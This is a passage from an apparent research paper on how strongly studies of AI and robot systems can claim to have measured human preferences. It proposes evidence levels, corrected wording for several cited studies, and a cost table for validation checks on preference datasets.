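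These margins apply only to the population the researchers sampled from, such as contractors who passed a screening test. An average can also hide large differences between groups. An overall accuracy of 73 percent could come from 80 percent accuracy for two thirds of the participants and 59 percent for the rest. An author who writes "human preferences" should have sampled the populations readers will assume it covers, and should report the accuracy for each.

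### Four claims and their corrected wording

Nikolaidis and colleagues write that their drilling robot's behaviour "will be aligned to the preference of this new user". The evidence supports a narrower sentence: "The algorithm sorted 18 people by when they drilled each screw and agreed with an expert's labels 96.5 percent of the time." That agreement falls short of level 1 because it isn't a prediction. Most participants placed the screws in the same order as before when they later worked with the real robot, but this concerns their own part of the job, not what they wanted from the robot. The existing data would allow a level 1 test. Each person gave three demonstrations, so the algorithm could use two to predict the drilling order in the third, and the researchers could compare its accuracy with that of always predicting the more common order. For level 2, the participants would also have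 to come back on another day and rate both ways of drilling.

A system that has learned a woman's driving style from demonstrations can reach level 1 for how she drives if it predicts her new drives better than a model of the average driver does, but that doesn't establish any level for how she wants a car to drive her. Its weights may be wrong even if it imitates her well. In the version of feature matching that Nikolaidis and colleagues used, for example, the program stopped once its behaviour was close enough to the demonstrations, then reported the average of the weights from the second half of its search. To find out what she wants, researchers would need her to rate several styles as a passenger, including on roads where different weights lead to different drives. Until then, suitable wording could be: "The system drives this road much as she does. We have not tested whether she wants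 a car to drive her that way."

Suppose a paper reports only that its reward model predicted 73 percent of held-out choices by 40 annotators, and concludes that the model has learned human values. The figure supports level 1 at most, and without a baseline the model might be doing little more than counting words. Level 2 would require repeated choices, a second way of asking and a refit under another model of choice. Level 3 would require the annotators' choices on new subjects and their judgements of optimised answers. A corrected conclusion would be: "The reward model predicted 73 percent of new choices by 40 annotators who followed our instructions. We did not compare it with a simpler rule."

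The meal-assistance study by Silver and colleagues reaches level 1 and has some of the evidence for level 2, because it used two ways of asking. It lacks answers from another day and a comparison with what most people choose, and level 3 would also require real meals. The system learns limits more than rankings, because it sorts dips and plate positions into acceptable and unacceptable. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that this suits some preferences badly, such as wanting the robot to move as fast as is safe. The study still supports this claim: "From the second imagined meal on, 60 online participants tended to prefer choices learned from their own answers to those of a system that had learned nothing about them."

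### Whether a useful system needs a valid measure

A factory manager who claims only that the drilling robot saves time doesn't need to show that it has measured anyone's preferences. The evidence for that claim would be the number of finished workbenches per hour and how often people have to correct the robot. Similarly, the developers of a chatbot that people find helpful can report that people finish their work sooner with it and leave out the word "preferences".

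Wallach and colleagues discuss a similar objection, that current AI evaluations "kind of work" and everybody uses them. They reply that this is no longer good enough because companies are deploying these systems in more and more settings. Their reply does not fully answer the manager, whose robot may never leave the factory, but it matters as soon as someone wants to use the system for something else. Forecasts of patients' costs may be useful for planning a budget, but they were harmful as a guide to who needed care. If we don't know what a score measures, it is hard to tell which new uses will go wrong.

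### Whether any preference claim could pass

The criteria require evidence and stated assumptions, not proof, so a claim above level 1 can meet them even though behaviour alone can't identify a reward function, people change their answers, and nobody can observe a preference directly. Jacobs and Wallach stress that construct validity is always a matter of degree.

Even measuring height involves assumptions, such as whether shoes and hair count. The errors can also be systematic. On dating websites, both men and women exaggerate their height, but men do so more often and by more. We can still measure height by having people take off their shoes and using a ruler.

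Some preferences seem stable enough to pass. In the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, participants hardly ever changed their answers when nearly everyone agreed on which patient should get the kidney. If participants' ratings of the two patients and another model of choice both gave the same ranking, a level 2 claim about those pairs would be reasonable. A claim about the controversial pairs would need weaker wording, and for some people the right conclusion might be that they had no preference.

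Some claims based on a reward function can be justified even when the function is ambiguous. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* recommends asking whether the same action is justified under every possibility the evidence leaves open. A woman who picks A over B 75 percent of the time may like A a lot or only slightly more, but a chatbot should give her A either way. The evidence therefore supports the claim that she prefers A, but not a claim about how strongly she prefers it.

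The sceptic is probably right that level 4 claims will be rare, because they require a person to have a settled view of her own values and researchers to have thought of the other reasons she might have for her choices.

### What the cheapest checks cost

The objection that validation takes too much work has some force. Hawkins and colleagues note that the full validity argument for the Test of English as a Foreign Language took a book, and that such arguments often take years and several studies. But researchers can claim less, and some useful checks need no new data. Many researchers skip even the easy checks. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no agreement statistic that corrects for chance. Caban chose the papers to cover known problems, so the share may be lower elsewhere. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark articles and found that only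 35.2 percent compared the results with another benchmark for a similar phenomenon.

For a dataset of 1,000 comparisons, the following set would be about the smallest that is still informative.

| Check | New judgements | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1: compare the model with simple baselines and report margins of error | 0 | An accuracy of 73 percent, to within about 3 points |
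| Level 2: refit the rewards under another model of choice | 0 | Whether the ranking depends on the formula |
| Level 2: repeat 100 pairs two weeks later, half of them with the answers in the opposite order | 100 | A repeat rate of 80 percent, to within about 8 points |
| Level 2: rate both answers separately in 50 pairs | 100 | Whether ratings and picks agree, to within about 11 points |
| Level 3: compare 100 pairs on a new subject | 100 | An accuracy of 73 percent, to within about 9 points |
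| Level 3: compare 200 pairs of answers from before and after optimisation, at once and a month later | 400 | A true preference of 60 to 40 for the optimised answers, about four times in five |

The 3-point margin at level 1 requires testing on each of the 1,000 comparisons once. The researchers can do this by splitting the comparisons into five parts, training on four, testing on the fifth, and repeating until they have tested on each part. Comparisons that share a prompt should stay in the same part, or the researchers may test the model on answers it was trained on.

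Level 1 therefore needs no new judgements, level 2 needs 200 and level 3 needs 700 in total. At 50 cents per judgement, the dataset costs $500, the level 2 checks add $100 and all the checks up to level 3 add $350. If each judgement takes a minute, level 2 takes about 3 hours and 20 minutes and level 3 takes under 12 hours in total. Expert annotators would cost far more, but the checks would still add 20 percent to the cost of the dataset for level 2 and 70 percent for level 3. These figures leave out the researchers' time and the cost of training a chatbot. Picking the best of 16 answers avoids the training but supports only a claim about that milder optimisation.

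The margins are rough, and they widen if a few people supply most of the picks. A hundred repeats still give a useful estimate. In the earlier calculation, correcting for a repeat rate of 80 percent raised the agreement accuracy from 75 to 82 percent. If the true repeat rate is between 72 and 88 percent, the corrected figure is between about 79 and 88 percent.

If 20 people made the 1,000 comparisons, 100 repeats give only five per person, which is enough to describe the group but not any one member. Repeating 20 pairs with each person would take 400 judgements instead of 100.

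The time needed for level 4 is harder to estimate because most of the work is not annotation. A researcher might take 10 minutes a pair, or about 17 hours, to write 100 pairs in which candour and length favour different answers. Interviewing 20 people twice, for half an hour each time, would take another 20 hours.

Repeats require the same annotators to return, so before collecting the first comparison, researchers should ask them for permission to contact them again. A team that can no longer reach its annotators can still compare the model with simple baselines and write the level 1 sentence.
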